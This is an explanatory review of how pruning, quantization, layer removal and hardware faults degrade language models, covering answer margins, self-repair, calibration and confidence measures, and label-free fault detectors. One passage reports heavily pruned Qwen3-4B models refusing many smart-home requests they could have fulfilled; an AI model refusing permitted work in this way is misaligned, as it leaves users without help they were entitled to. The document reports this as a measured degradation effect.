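Damage changes a model's answer only when it makes a wrong token score higher than the right one. Suppose a model scores Canberra, the right answer, at 5 and Sydney at 3. If damage lowers Canberra's score to 4, the model still writes Canberra, but if the score falls to 2, it writes Sydney. The right token's original lead therefore matters as much as the size of the damage. Wang and Bagci used this idea to explain why some abilities outlast others. It may also explain why a model can lose a fact and keep its grammar, though there is much less evidence for this.

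### The lead that damage has to overcome

The answer margin, m, is the gap in log-probability between the correct answer and its strongest rival. It equals the gap between their scores, so Canberra's margin over Sydney is 2. Damage moves this margin by an amount that varies from question to question. Wang and Bagci write the amount as σξ, where σ is the size of the disturbance at a given dose and ξ is a random number. A correct answer survives as long as

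$$m + \sigma\xi > 0$$

Doubling both m and σ leaves the chance of survival unchanged, so that chance depends only on m/σ. The share of ability kept on a task must then depend only on μ/σ, where μ is the task's typical margin.

Their experiments had already shown that this share roughly follows the curve $e^{-nh}$, where n is the task's fragility and h is the strength of the damage. The product nh must therefore depend only on μ/σ, even though n belongs to the task and h to the damage. Only a power of the ratio splits into two such factors:

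$$n \propto \mu^{-\beta}, \qquad h \propto \sigma^{\beta}$$

The argument doesn't determine the value of β, which would be 2 if the strength of the damage grew with the variance of the disturbance, σ². The median estimate across the eight models was 1.95, but individual estimates ranged from 0.74 to 3.07.

With β = 2, a task with half the margin has four times the fragility. At a dose that leaves the more secure task with 90% of its ability, the weaker task keeps 0.9⁴, or about 66%. When the more secure task is down to 70%, the weaker one keeps 0.7⁴, or about 24%. These numbers depend on the fitted curve. If each question had only two options and the disturbance followed a bell curve centred on zero, the weaker task would keep about 59% and 40% instead, but it would still fail much earlier than the more secure one.

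The evidence for whole tasks is fairly good. In every model, tasks with smaller margins failed earlier, and the margin explained a median of 63% of the variation in fragility between tasks. It predicted fragility better than the intact model's accuracy did in six of seven models, which suggests that a small margin isn't just a sign of a hard task. The estimate of β is less secure. Wang and Bagci label it exploratory because they had already seen the data. They have preregistered a test in two new models, but their list of outcomes doesn't include β.

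The evidence is weak for single questions, where the derivation starts. When models had to write the answer themselves, a question's margin had a correlation of only 0.09 to 0.13 with its survival under compression. Its survival under random damage predicted this much better, with correlations of 0.58 to 0.71. Facts do seem to differ in how well they withstand damage, but the measured margin captures little of that difference. One likely reason is that the margin compares the answer with only a few listed options, while a written answer competes with the whole vocabulary. On science questions, the margin predicted survival much better when models chose from a list (0.55 to 0.66) than when they wrote the answer (0.04 to 0.27).

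*When Quantization Affects Confidence of Large Language Models?* (2024) had already proposed the basic idea, explaining losses from quantization by how confident the model was beforehand. The idea also fits the finding that pruned models could still pick some answers from a list even though they no longer wrote them, since a right answer that now ranks second overall can still rank above three listed alternatives. In the smaller Qwen models, however, Wen and colleagues found that pruning more often destroyed the ability to recognize the answer as well.

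### How an error can be confident

With only two candidates, scores of 5 for Canberra and 3 for Sydney give Canberra a probability of 88%. If damage lowers Canberra's score by 3, Sydney gets 73%, even though its score hasn't changed. A larger drop makes the mistake look more certain. If Canberra loses 6 points, Sydney gets 98%.

Damage can also push all the scores closer together. If the gap shrinks from 2 to 0.5, the model still ranks Canberra first, but gives it a probability of only 62%. A slight further disturbance could then put Sydney ahead with little more than 50%. Both outcomes fit the margin account, which covers only the order of the answers, not the size of the lead. Measurements are needed to show which outcome is more common in damaged models.

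### From facts to grammar

Wang and Bagci measured margins for tasks such as arithmetic and naming capitals, so extending their account to grammar is an inference. After "The capital of Australia is", a model might score Canberra at 5, Sydney at 3 and the word "of" at −6. A shift of just over 2 points would put Sydney ahead of Canberra, while "of" would need more than 9 points to pass even Sydney. If Canberra lost its lead, the highest-scoring word would still be a city.

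Damaged LLaVA made the same kind of error when it called peas "corn". Yang and colleagues suggest that it seldom confused words that merely sound alike because it doesn't index words by sound. If so, the words it could most easily confuse with the right one are mostly those with related meanings, and a small disturbance would tend to produce a plausible mistake.

Grammar's frequency in training text is another reason to expect it to have large margins. Bulgaria and Sofia occur together about 541,000 times in Dolma, the training text that Wang and Bagci searched. That is a lot for one fact, but basic rules of word order apply in almost every sentence. If frequent patterns withstand damage better, as frequent answers did in their experiment, grammar should outlast most facts.

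A long fluent answer requires many more acceptable choices in a row than a short factual one. If each token in a 200-token answer had a 1% chance of being visibly wrong, only 13% of such answers would be free of faults. At 0.1%, 82% would be. The margins for grammar therefore have to be very large to keep a long answer readable. Once the disturbance is big enough to overcome them, faults should appear in nearly every long answer, which fits the gibberish researchers see at high doses.

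### Has anyone measured both?

Few studies directly compare grammar and facts in the same damaged model. *Bridging Brains and Models* (2025) comes close by testing grammar and sentence meaning in OLMoE, a mixture-of-experts model. The grammar test, BLiMP, checks whether a model prefers the grammatical version of two nearly identical sentences. The meaning tests check how well it judges whether two sentences mean similar things. Removing a single expert lowered the meaning score from 0.569 to 0.447, a loss of 21%. It also lowered the BLiMP score from 75.4 to 71.8. Since guessing earns 50 on BLiMP, the model lost about 14% of its ability above chance.

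The researchers then removed experts in larger groups, starting with those that mattered most for meaning. The meaning score collapsed to 0.107 after the first 10% were removed, but the text became incoherent only beyond about 20%. When they started with the experts that mattered most for grammar, the text became incoherent beyond 10%. A model can therefore lose most of its ability to compare meanings before its text becomes incoherent. But comparing sentences isn't the same as recalling facts, and ordinary damage isn't aimed at the experts that matter most for meaning.

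Other studies measured either linguistic competence or factual knowledge, but not both. *Linguistic properties and model scale in brain encoding* (2026) reports that models of about 3 billion parameters mostly kept their scores on FlashHolmes, a test of linguistic competence, after quantization. *Compressing LLMs* (2023) tested pruned models on FreebaseQA, a set of trivia questions. Several pruning methods preserved performance up to 20 to 25% sparsity, but all failed by 30 to 35%.

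Many papers use perplexity as a rough measure of fluency. *LLMs can Compress LLMs* (2026), summarizing the same trivia tests, reports an accuracy loss of over 97% for methods that remove weights in a fixed pattern, while perplexity stayed reasonable. To see how this can happen, suppose one token in 50 depends on a fact, and pruning makes those tokens 20 times less probable. Because perplexity averages over all tokens, it rises by only about 6%, so it can stay nearly stable even when a model has lost most of its facts.

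Computer code is the main evidence against the idea that grammar survives damage. Shrestha and colleagues found that models with missing layers still struggled to write valid code after repair. The models did worse when the prompt described the task in ordinary language than when it supplied the start of the function. A small slip is more likely to break code than prose, and the margins in code may also be smaller. The claim that grammar is sturdier than facts should be limited to ordinary prose until someone measures the margins for both in the same model and then damages it.

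### When other parts of the network compensate

In the margin account, damage disturbs the final scores, but the rest of the network can reduce that disturbance before it reaches the output. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found in *The Hydra Effect* that when they disabled one attention layer, another compensated. This happened even in models trained without dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training and so might teach it to cope without them.

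Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measured how much the rest of a network compensates when a single attention head is disabled on ordinary text. If a head adds 0.5 to the correct token's score, and disabling it lowers that score by only 0.2, the rest of the network has made up 0.3, which they call self-repair. It occurred in several model families but was incomplete and erratic. For the same head, it could fall far short of the original contribution on one token and exceed it on another.

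Some of this repair happens without a backup component. Suppose one component adds 1 to a score and a later component responds by subtracting 0.7, for a net gain of 0.3. Disabling the first component also stops the subtraction, so the score falls by 0.3 instead of 1.

Normalization also contributes, because removing a component usually makes the total signal smaller, and rescaling it to the standard size enlarges what remains. Rushing and Nanda estimate that this offsets around 30% of a removed attention head's direct contribution, though they treat the number as a rough guide. Rescaling probably prevents few wrong answers, because it also enlarges the scores of competing answers. For example, a 2% enlargement raises a score of 15 by 0.3 but increases a lead of 2 over a competing answer by only 0.04.

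Researchers disagree about whether self-repair also involves backups that start working only after a failure. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that the compensating parts are active all along. They studied four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters that judged statements true or false. In each model, one or two neurons accounted for more than half of the verdict. Instead of simply disabling these neurons, the researchers changed their signal in steps and measured how much each later component contributed to the right verdict:

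$$E(\lambda) = a + \gamma\lambda$$

Here λ is 1 for the normal signal, 0 when the signal no longer distinguishes true from false, and −1 when it is reversed. With a = 1 and γ = −3, for example, a component contributes −2 normally, −0.5 at half strength and +1 when the signal is gone. If a component were a backup that activated only after a failure, its contribution would stay flat and then jump. Of 81 later components, 68 followed a sloping line, and 52 of those opposed the main neurons in the intact model. Normalization explained at most 4.5% of the compensation the researchers checked.

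*Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) instead describes dormant backups that have little effect until the main components are gone. Both kinds may exist, because Ahmad and colleagues examined only two narrow tasks. For the true-or-false judgments, they selected components tied to words for truth and falsity. In the other task, a small GPT-2 model had to complete a sentence with the right name, and seven of the ten attention heads they could test followed the same kind of line. The difference affects how much mild damage shows, because a part that always pushes back softens even a slight loss, while a dormant backup helps only after a larger one.

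Self-repair doesn't clearly favour grammar over facts. Rushing and Nanda suggest that each layer may improve a running guess at the next token, so later layers can still make a correction that an earlier one failed to make. But they also observed informally that attention heads with very basic functions, such as attending to the previous token or continuing a pattern from earlier in the text, don't seem to be repaired. If that holds, large margins explain surviving fluency better than self-repair does.

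### Larger models recover less of the loss

Self-repair also seems to weaken as models grow. In *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026) tested it with sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", which the model has to continue with "Mary". They disabled the attention heads that retrieve the name and compared six Pythia models at the same direct loss, a drop of 0.5 in Mary's lead over John.

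In the smallest model, with 410 million parameters, the rest of the network restored about 0.55, so Mary's lead ended up slightly larger than before. In the largest, with 12 billion parameters, about 0.38 of the 0.5 loss remained. Much of the difference came from heads that normally suppress the retrieved name. They subtracted about 1.1 from Mary's lead in the smallest model but only 0.2 in the largest, so the largest model had less suppression to release. Its other heads still helped to compensate. In a related test with a direct loss of about 0.85, preventing selected heads from adjusting increased the harm by about 0.30.

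Rounding the retrieval heads' weights to 4 bits gave a similar result. The share of the direct loss that reached the output rose from 55% in the smallest Pythia model to 91% in the largest, though not steadily. In the OPT family, it rose from 41% at 125 million parameters to 98% at 6.7 billion. When the researchers pruned half of the heads instead, repair declined with model size if the selection included many of the top retrieval heads, but showed no steady trend if the selection was more typical.

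"Brittle" is a strong word for these results. The 12-billion-parameter model normally favoured the right name by 4.3, so losing 0.38 would rarely change its answer. The study also covers only one kind of sentence, and the researchers deliberately left the suppressing heads intact, though real compression might damage them too.

In an earlier study, *Too Big to Fail*, Li, Sheng and colleagues (2024) found that larger GPT-2 models needed a disproportionately larger share of their attention heads disabled before they degraded as much as smaller ones. This differs from the result of Gupta and colleagues but doesn't contradict it. They compared models after an equal direct loss, which leaves out how much damage it takes to cause that loss. A large model could need more damage to suffer the same loss and still recover less from it. An engineer who finds that a compression setting is harmless in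 a small model therefore still has to test it in the large one.

### A parallel with semantic dementia

Semantic dementia is a brain disease that gradually destroys knowledge of words and things, but speech usually stays fluent and grammatical. Patients lose unfamiliar knowledge before familiar knowledge, and they lose the ability to name a thing before the ability to recognize it. Their errors also tend towards familiar answers. Wang and Bagci found all three patterns in damaged language models.

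*Revisiting the Role of Relearning in Semantic Dementia* (2025) describes how patients' errors change over time. At first they confuse members of the same category, calling a robin a sparrow, for example. Later they confuse things from different categories, and eventually they lose the fine distinctions and may call the robin just an animal. They also tend to call every member of a category by the name of its most typical member. The early errors fit the margin account, since a sparrow is a closer rival to a robin than a dog is.

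Small artificial networks showed similar patterns decades ago. Hinton and Shallice (1991) damaged an attractor network to study the loss of reading after brain injury. An attractor network tends to settle into one of the patterns it has learned, so it can easily give a wrong but valid answer. Wang and Bagci cite this work and a 2004 model of semantic memory. These networks had only 100 to 300 units, and they reproduced the regularities wherever researchers damaged them.

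Wang and Bagci compare only what is lost and in what order, and don't claim a shared mechanism. A language model computes each token in a single pass through its layers rather than settling into a stored pattern. Semantic dementia mainly affects the front of the temporal lobes on both sides of the brain, whereas pruning and quantization usually affect every layer. The network in *Revisiting the Role of Relearning in Semantic Dementia* reproduced the patients' errors while it relearned after the damage, but a pruned language model learns nothing more unless someone retrains it.

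## Does a damaged model's confidence fall along with its accuracy?

A fluent error reads like a right answer, but the model may assign it a lower probability. If a damaged model's confidence fell along with its accuracy, software could withhold doubtful answers or warn the user. Confidence would have to fall about as much as accuracy overall, and it would have to be lower for wrong answers than for right ones. A model can meet one of these conditions without the other, so researchers measure them separately.

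### Measuring calibration and ranking

Expected calibration error (ECE) compares confidence with accuracy. Researchers sort a model's answers into groups with similar confidence, find the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and average the gaps, with larger groups counting for more:

$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_k \frac{n_k}{N}\,\bigl|\mathrm{accuracy}_k - \mathrm{confidence}_k\bigr|$$

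Here n_k is the number of answers in group k, and N is the total number of answers. An ECE of 0 means confidence matches accuracy in every group.

AUC measures how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. It is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. An AUC of 1 means every right answer has higher confidence than every wrong one, and 0.5 is no better than guessing.

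The table below gives both measures for three invented models that each answer 100 questions.

| Invented model | Answers and their confidence | Right answers | ECE | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | 50 at 90%, 50 at 60% | 45 and 30 | 0 | 0.70 |
| Damaged | 50 at 90%, 50 at 60% | 25 and 15 | 0.35 | 0.60 |
| Collapsed | 100 at 2% | 1 | 0.01 | 0.50 |

The damaged model is as confident as the intact one but right much less often. The gap between its confidence and its accuracy is 40 points in one half of its answers and 30 in the other, so its expected calibration error (ECE) is 0.35. Pairing each of its 40 right answers with each of its 60 wrong ones gives 2,400 pairs. The right answer has higher confidence in 875 of them and equal confidence in 1,150. Counting each tie as half, the AUC is 0.60.

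Expected calibration error (ECE) can improve while a model gets worse. The collapsed model gets 99 of 100 questions wrong, but its ECE is almost perfect because ECE measures the gap between confidence and accuracy, and both are close to zero.

Real models can become better calibrated even as they lose accuracy. Wu and colleagues tested 105 combinations of model and compression setting on PopQA's factual questions, and expected calibration error (ECE) was lower than in the intact model in 100 of them. Some of the largest improvements came from models that had lost nearly all their accuracy. The changes were small, at most about 2.5 percentage points, because the researchers had already rescaled each model's confidence to match its accuracy.

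### Confident errors before and after damage

Intact models also make confident mistakes. In 2024, *When Quantization Affects Confidence of Large Language Models?* measured the effect of rounding weights to 4 bits with GPTQ. In the HellaSwag test, a model chooses the most plausible ending for a short passage. Before quantization, four models with about 7 billion parameters each had an average confidence of 95 to 96% in their wrong choices. Quantization changed this by about 0.2 points at most.

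The probability that the models gave to the correct ending, whether or not they chose it, fell more clearly, from 56.8% to 53.7% in LLaMA and from 61.1% to 59.7% in Mistral. LLaMA's calibration error on HellaSwag rose by about a tenth, though on some other tests the quantized models were slightly better calibrated than the originals. The largest shifts came on passages where the intact model had been unsure. A confident wrong answer therefore doesn't by itself show that a model is damaged.

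Confidence fell more slowly than accuracy under the much heavier damage in Wang and Bagci's exploratory analysis. They measured confidence as the highest probability among the listed options.

Some of that overconfidence may come from the way a model's scores are converted into probabilities. Suppose damage has erased the information a model needs to answer a four-option question, leaving it with random scores, such as 1 for one option and 0 for the other three. The standard formula gives the top option a probability of 48%, but that option is correct only a quarter of the time. One option nearly always scores highest by chance, and the formula turns that lead into confidence. Confidence would fall to 25% only if the damage made all four scores equal.

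Wang and Bagci also calculated AUC and compared damaged and intact models at similar levels of accuracy. This comparison is sensible because a model's confidence may be less informative on tasks that are harder for it. However, they show the AUC results only in charts. The slower fall in average confidence doesn't by itself show whether damage also makes confidence worse at ranking correct answers above wrong ones, because a model can be overconfident by the same amount on every answer.

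### Confidence in lost answers

Wu and colleagues also measured how confident the compressed models were in their answers to questions they could no longer get right. Their raw measure is the geometric mean of the probabilities the model gave to the tokens in its answer. For example, a two-token answer with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.4 scores 0.6, the square root of their product.

They then rescaled this number separately for each compressed model, using a fifth of the questions to fit a rising curve from raw confidence to the share of answers that were right. A rescaled confidence of 0.5 therefore means that about half of that model's answers with similar raw confidence are right, not that the model assigned its answer a probability of 50%.

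The table shows the median rescaled confidence in lost PopQA answers for Llama-3.1-8B, grouped by how well known the subject of the question is.

| Compression | Obscure subjects | Middle group | Popular subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPTQ, 4 bits | 0.50 | 0.56 | 0.60 |
| Wanda, 30% sparsity | 0.51 | 0.53 | 0.59 |
| 5% of layers removed | 0.46 | 0.49 | 0.51 |

Even the intact Llama answered only 26% of all PopQA questions correctly, so a typical lost answer looked about twice as trustworthy as the model's average answer. If a company showed users only the answers that looked at least 50% likely to be right, then under 4-bit GPTQ its filter would let through about half of the lost answers about obscure subjects and more than half of the other lost answers.

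Wu and colleagues describe this as overconfidence, but their rescaled numbers don't show that, because even a perfectly calibrated model is wrong on half the answers it gives with 50% confidence. The medians do show that low confidence doesn't single out the lost answers, so filtering by confidence wouldn't reliably remove them.

Under 2-bit GPTQ and 2-bit AWQ, another quantization method, the median rescaled confidence fell almost to zero. The rescaling produces this result for any model that is nearly always wrong, so the drop doesn't show that these models had become less confident. If a model gave every answer 99% confidence and got 1% right, its rescaled confidence would be 0.01.

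Median confidence for 2-bit OmniQuant, a third method, stayed at around 0.4, which is hard to explain. The compressed model got at most 1.85% of the questions right, so it must have lost the answers to at least 24% of them. If half of those lost answers had a confidence of 0.4 or more, they alone would bring average confidence over all questions to nearly 5%, more than twice the model's accuracy. Proper rescaling should have prevented that. Until someone explains the discrepancy, this figure is weak evidence that confidence can stay high when accuracy collapses.

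Under milder compression, confidence in lost answers doesn't always fall as the damage grows. Removing 15% of Qwen3-8B's layers instead of 10% raised the share of known answers it lost from 58.3% to 61.2%, but it also raised the median confidence in lost answers about obscure subjects from 0.62 to 0.72. Confidence wasn't reliably higher for popular subjects, either. The median was higher for popular subjects than for obscure ones in 55 of 105 combinations on PopQA, about what chance would give, and in 78 of 105 on Head-to-Tail.

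### When calibration and accuracy move separately

An engineer who checks only accuracy can miss a change in confidence. In *Don't Go Breaking My LLM*, Tropeano, Maistro and colleagues (2026) removed up to 16 attention layers, one at a time, from five Llama, Mistral and Qwen models with 4 to 8 billion parameters. They kept all the feed-forward layers, whose removal does much more harm. They gave the models eight tests, including science exams, yes-or-no questions about a passage, and judging whether a review or tweet is positive.

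Removing eight attention layers lowered most accuracy scores by less than 6 points. Mistral's accuracy on easy science questions, for example, fell from 80.9% to 79.8%. Calibration tended to worsen in 31 of the 40 combinations of model and test, and in 30 of the 40 it rose and fell in ways that accuracy did not.

Even a small shift in the scores can change a model's confidence without changing which answer scores highest. A model that stays 80% accurate becomes underconfident if its average confidence drops from 80% to 65%, and overconfident if it rises to 95%. Expected calibration error (ECE) would be 0.15 in both cases, provided that confidence in all the answers shifted together, so ECE alone doesn't show whether the model is underconfident or overconfident.

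Tropeano and colleagues suggest that average confidence fell as they removed layers, and that individual answers may have become either over- or underconfident. They offer this as an explanation but didn't test it separately. The difference matters in practice because people make unnecessary checks when a model is underconfident and miss errors when it is overconfident.

Confidence and accuracy moved separately most clearly on tests where accuracy was itself erratic. Removing one attention layer raised Llama 2's score on a set of film reviews from 62% to 78%. The model had probably favoured one of the two labels too often, and the removal happened to correct the balance. It is unlikely to have become much better at understanding reviews. On another set of film reviews, its score stayed at 49% throughout, no better than chance.

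The science exams are better evidence because accuracy declined more smoothly on them. Calibration worsened in 14 of 15 combinations, but it moved independently of accuracy in only five. Removing attention layers seems to harm calibration fairly reliably. The evidence that this happens without any sign in the accuracy comes mostly from the less stable tests.

The two Qwen models were an exception, because their calibration improved on the tests of positive and negative sentiment. Tropeano and colleagues think the models' confidence and accuracy may have fallen together, which would be a mild version of what happens in a collapsed model.

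These results don't show whether damage also worsens the ranking. *Quantisation Reshapes the Metacognitive Geometry of Language Models* (Cacioli, 2026) tested two versions of Llama-3-8B, one with 16 bits per weight and one with about 5, on the same 3,000 trivia questions. The table shows the AUC for each subject.

| Subject | AUC at 16 bits | AUC at about 5 bits |
|---|---|---|
| Arts | 0.680 | 0.710 |
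| History | 0.672 | 0.669 |
| Geography | 0.668 | 0.629 |
| Science | 0.643 | 0.619 |

The average was about 0.67 at 16 bits and 0.66 at 5 bits, so mild quantization hardly changed the ranking, which was already mediocre. Cacioli emphasizes that the order of the four subjects stayed the same. This is modest evidence of stability, because four subjects would keep the same order by chance once in 24 times, and the top three are almost tied at 16 bits.

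Another measure in the same study, the M-ratio, changed completely. It divides how well confidence separates right from wrong answers by how well it should do so given the model's performance on the questions. By this measure, arts went from the best subject at 16 bits (1.54) to the worst at 5 bits (0.61). Cacioli traced the reshuffling to the performance score in the denominator, which was low and shifted erratically between formats. Anyone looking only at the M-ratio would have concluded that quantization had reorganized the model's confidence, although the underlying ranking had barely moved.

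### What one temperature can repair

Temperature scaling is a common way to correct overconfidence. Engineers divide all of a model's scores by one number, the temperature T, before converting them to probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

Researchers choose the temperature, T, using a set of questions with known answers, so that the model's probabilities fit those answers as well as possible. A temperature above 1 lowers the model's confidence in every answer, and a temperature below 1 raises it. For example, with two candidates that score 5 and 3, the top one has a probability of 88% at T = 1 and 73% at T = 2.

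Applying a temperature can't change the confidence ranking when there are two options, because the answer with the bigger lead still has the higher confidence. With more options, a few answers may swap places, but the temperature contains no information about which are right.

Suppose a correction lowered the damaged model's confidence in the first table from 90% to 50% and from 60% to 30%. Its ECE would fall from 0.35 to 0, but its AUC would stay at 0.60. Half of its most confident answers would still be wrong, and no confidence cut-off could separate them from the right ones. The correction would still be useful, because a system that required 80% confidence would now reject all of these answers, including the 25 wrong ones it would have accepted before.

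Tan, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence under Visual Token Pruning*, tested whether confidence falls along with accuracy in models that answer questions about images. They removed parts of the input and left the weights intact, so their study is only analogous to damaging a model. Its advantage is that they knew exactly what information was missing. LLaVA-1.5 turns an image into 576 tokens, and several methods save computation by keeping only some of them. FastV keeps the tokens that receive the most attention, while coverage selection keeps a varied set that represents the whole image. The researchers asked 9,000 yes-or-no questions about whether an object appears in a picture.

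| Image tokens kept | Accuracy | ECE | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 576 | 87.0% | 0.040 | 0.801 |
| 64, coverage selection | 85.1% | 0.025 | 0.810 |
| 64, FastV | 71.1% | 0.214 | 0.674 |

With FastV, 24% of the answers given with at least 90% confidence were wrong, compared with 5.7% when the model had the whole image. Fitting a separate temperature to each pruned version lowered every expected calibration error (ECE) to 0.07 or less. This could not make confidence any better at separating correct answers from wrong ones, so FastV's AUC stayed at 0.674.

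The errors came mainly from questions for which the selection method had removed every token showing the object. Across seven methods, there were 4,557 such answers. Accuracy on them fell from 59% with the full image to 17%, but average confidence went from 0.80 to 0.82. The shortened input doesn't indicate that anything is missing. In one example, a bus fills much of the picture, but the remaining tokens cover only 3% of it, and the model answered with 96% confidence that there was no bus. Restoring up to eight tokens showing the object raised accuracy from 5% to 65% on the questions where FastV had removed it.

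Like a missing token, a missing weight leaves no marker. But a missing token affects one image, while a missing weight changes the calculation for many different inputs. We therefore can't simply apply the numbers for images to damaged weights. The coverage results also show that losing information doesn't have to ruin confidence. The effect depends on whether the lost information includes the evidence needed for a particular answer.

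Cacioli cites a 2025 study by Liu and colleagues as evidence that recalibrating quantized models after compression can work. Recalibration suits planned compression because engineers know when it happened and can test the compressed model on questions with known answers. Hardware faults happen without warning, and if one makes a model less accurate without lowering its confidence, a temperature fitted before the fault will leave the model overconfident.

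Training a model to be more confident when it is right doesn't necessarily make its confidence better at separating right answers from wrong ones. Cacioli fine-tuned Llama-3-8B this way on science questions, which doubled the average confidence gap between right and wrong answers, but a preregistered test showed no improvement in how well confidence separated them. The average gap can grow because the model becomes even more confident in right answers that already stood out, while its confidence in right and wrong answers still overlaps on hard questions.

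### Pruning with the ranking in mind

If recalibration can't restore lost distinctions, engineers can try to preserve them during pruning. *Calibration-Preserving Pruning* (Shihab, Habib and Mondal, 2026) tries this for text classification, mainly with a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model. It evaluates the results by having the model list all plausible labels instead of just one.

To build such a list, the system first uses about 1,000 examples with known labels to find a cutoff probability that 90% of the correct labels meet or exceed. For each new text, it then lists every label whose probability meets the cutoff. The list contains the correct label about 90% of the time, however badly the model is damaged, as long as the new texts resemble the examples. Damage makes the list longer, however. After SparseGPT had removed half the model's weights, the average list for sorting encyclopedia entries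 into 14 categories contained 10.1 of them, which reflects the model's uncertainty but is nearly useless for classification.

Their method adds a term to each weight's pruning score:

$$I_j = \theta_j^2\;\mathbb{E}\!\left[\left(\frac{\partial s}{\partial \theta_j}\right)^2\right]$$

Here θ_j is the weight, s is the negative log-probability of the correct label, and E is the average over labelled examples. The derivative gives the effect of a small change in the weight. Pruning removes the whole weight, so multiplying the derivative by the weight estimates how much the probability of the correct label would shift. Pruning is more likely to keep weights with a large expected shift.

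Adding this term to SparseGPT shortened the average list from 10.1 to 8.6 categories and raised accuracy from 34.7% to 36.6%. Adding it to Wanda shortened the list from 11.2 to 9.0 but lowered accuracy from 31.0% to 29.5%. Across five datasets and three levels of sparsity, the SparseGPT version gave shorter lists in 13 of 15 cases.

Much of the gain seems to come from using labelled examples at all, since ordinary Wanda and SparseGPT use only unlabelled sample text. When Shihab and colleagues combined Wanda with an older method that also uses labels, the average list had 9.2 categories, too close to 9.0 to rule out chance. With SparseGPT, a version that concentrates on labels near the cut-off shortened the average list to 7.8 categories, still more than half of the 14, but it was somewhat less accurate and took more computing time.

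### Holding back doubtful answers

A system can also use confidence to decide which answers to redo or withhold. Tan and colleagues built a system that first answers from 64 image tokens and then, if confidence is low, answers again from the full image. They set the cut-off so that, on average, no more than 2% of the final answers should differ from those the model would give from the full image.

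With coverage selection, the system needed only 36% of the full model's computation, measured in tokens processed before answering. With FastV, it needed 105%, because it had to redo so many answers with the full image. Both versions met the same standard of reliability, but only the version whose confidence ranked its answers well saved any computation. If a damaged model's confidence ranks its answers poorly, a cautious system will likewise have to send nearly everything to a person or another model.

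A model can also refuse to answer, but refusing more often doesn't mean it has better judgement. In the smart-home study, the heavily pruned versions of Qwen3-4B refused so many requests they could have fulfilled that a refusal was no longer a reliable sign that a request was impossible.

All these studies measured confidence using the model's probabilities. They don't show whether a damaged model would write "I'm not sure" more often, or whether it would do so on the questions it gets wrong.

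## Can an automatic monitor notice damage without knowing the right answers?

A company that runs a chatbot rarely knows the right answers to its users' questions, so it can't measure accuracy on live traffic. Software can still monitor the text, the token probabilities, the activations (the values passed between layers), or other numbers inside the calculation. Engineers call these measurements label-free signals because nobody has to label the answers as right or wrong.

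### Checking the numbers

The monitor that needs the least computation checks for invalid numbers. In the simulated chip defects described earlier, only about 1% of the corrupted values were invalid, so this check alone misses a lot. Tyagi and colleagues trained small models on simulated faulty processors and checked the training error for invalid values. With float16 numbers, the check turned many crashes into brief spikes from which training recovered, but extreme silent degradation persisted. With bfloat16, it reduced both crashes and extreme silent degradation.

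A monitor can also look for valid numbers that are unusually large. In *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training*, Altenbernd and Wiesner (2026) found that some faults cause short spikes in the training error, the attention scores or the size of the weight adjustments, while others look like harmless numerical noise. Their detector checks for harmful adjustments and repeats the latest training step when it finds one. This worked well in models with up to 1.3 billion parameters.

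*TrainSDC* (2026) gives detection rates for a similar monitor, which recomputes one part of the attention calculation. The researchers corrupted 10, 1,000 or 100,000 numbers at a time while training two models with about a billion parameters or fewer. The monitor caught 41 to 43% of the smallest corruptions and 78 to 86% of the largest, with one false alarm in 1,628 clean steps. It caught every corruption made directly to the part it recomputes, so the misses came from the rest of the network. Some of the missed corruptions may have been too small to matter.

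Other monitors check the arithmetic while a finished model is answering. *Revisiting Cauchy-Schwarz Norm Bounds for SDC Detection in LLM Inference* (2026) proposes a cheap check based on a standard inequality:

$$|a\cdot b| \le \lVert a\rVert\,\lVert b\rVert$$

Multiplying two lists of numbers entry by entry and adding up the results can never give more than the product of the lists' sizes. For example, (3, 4) and (4, 3) both have size 5 (the square root of 3² + 4²), so the result can't exceed 25. The correct result is 24. In its simplest form, a check based on this limit would catch a fault that returns 3,000, but not one that returns 20 or 0. It therefore can't catch a correct value that turns into a zero, and zeros made up half of the corrupted values in the simulated chip defects.

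One existing method that Ma and colleagues list is to repeat the whole calculation and compare the results. This also catches small errors, but it doubles the computation. If a processor makes the same mistake every time, the results will match unless a different processor does the second run.

None of these arithmetic checks can detect pruning, quantization or layer removal, because the processor still performs every multiplication correctly, but with altered weights. Comparing the weights with a digital fingerprint of the originals can show whether any have changed, but an engineer who compressed the model already knows that. The comparison doesn't show how the change affected the answers.

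### Checking the text

Zhu, Conde and colleagues (2024), in *Concurrent Linguistic Error Detection (CLED) for Large Language Models*, built a monitor that needs only the model's text. It computes 16 simple features, such as the frequency of vowels, verbs, and words with the same letter three times in a row. A small classifier uses these features to flag text that looks like the product of a hardware fault. When text is flagged, the system runs the model again.

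The researchers flipped single bits in the weights of two older models. T5 summarized news articles, and OPUS-MT translated Chinese into English. The researchers kept flipping bits until they had 100 faults per model that changed at least one output. CLED missed 11% of the faulty summaries and 9% of the faulty translations, and it raised false alarms on 2% of the normal summaries and 1% of the normal translations. Checking a text took 11 milliseconds, compared with 453 to write a summary and 113 to write a translation.

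Most of the damaging flips were in the highest exponent bits, which often produced text such as "age .snaes-drubs of swaas". A spelling check would catch that too. Some flips made T5 give the same irrelevant output for every article. The researchers seem to have split the texts at random into training and test sets, so the classifier may have seen nearly identical outputs from the same fault during training. It could detect new faults at a lower rate.

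CLED can miss errors of meaning. Zhu and colleagues note that methods based on grammatical categories accept "I play melon" as readily as "I play basketball". CLED would likewise not flag "Sydney" in place of "Canberra". This limitation matters more for newer models. In most of Sun and colleagues' experiments with models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, most wrong outputs after a fault read normally.

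The design also assumes that the fault is temporary. If the second run triggers another alarm, CLED treats the alarm as false and accepts the text. This makes sense for a momentary bit flip, because the second run reloads the weights. But a pruned model that writes gibberish would trigger the alarm twice, and CLED would accept the gibberish. To detect permanent damage, an operator would have to count alarms over many answers instead of dismissing them one at a time.

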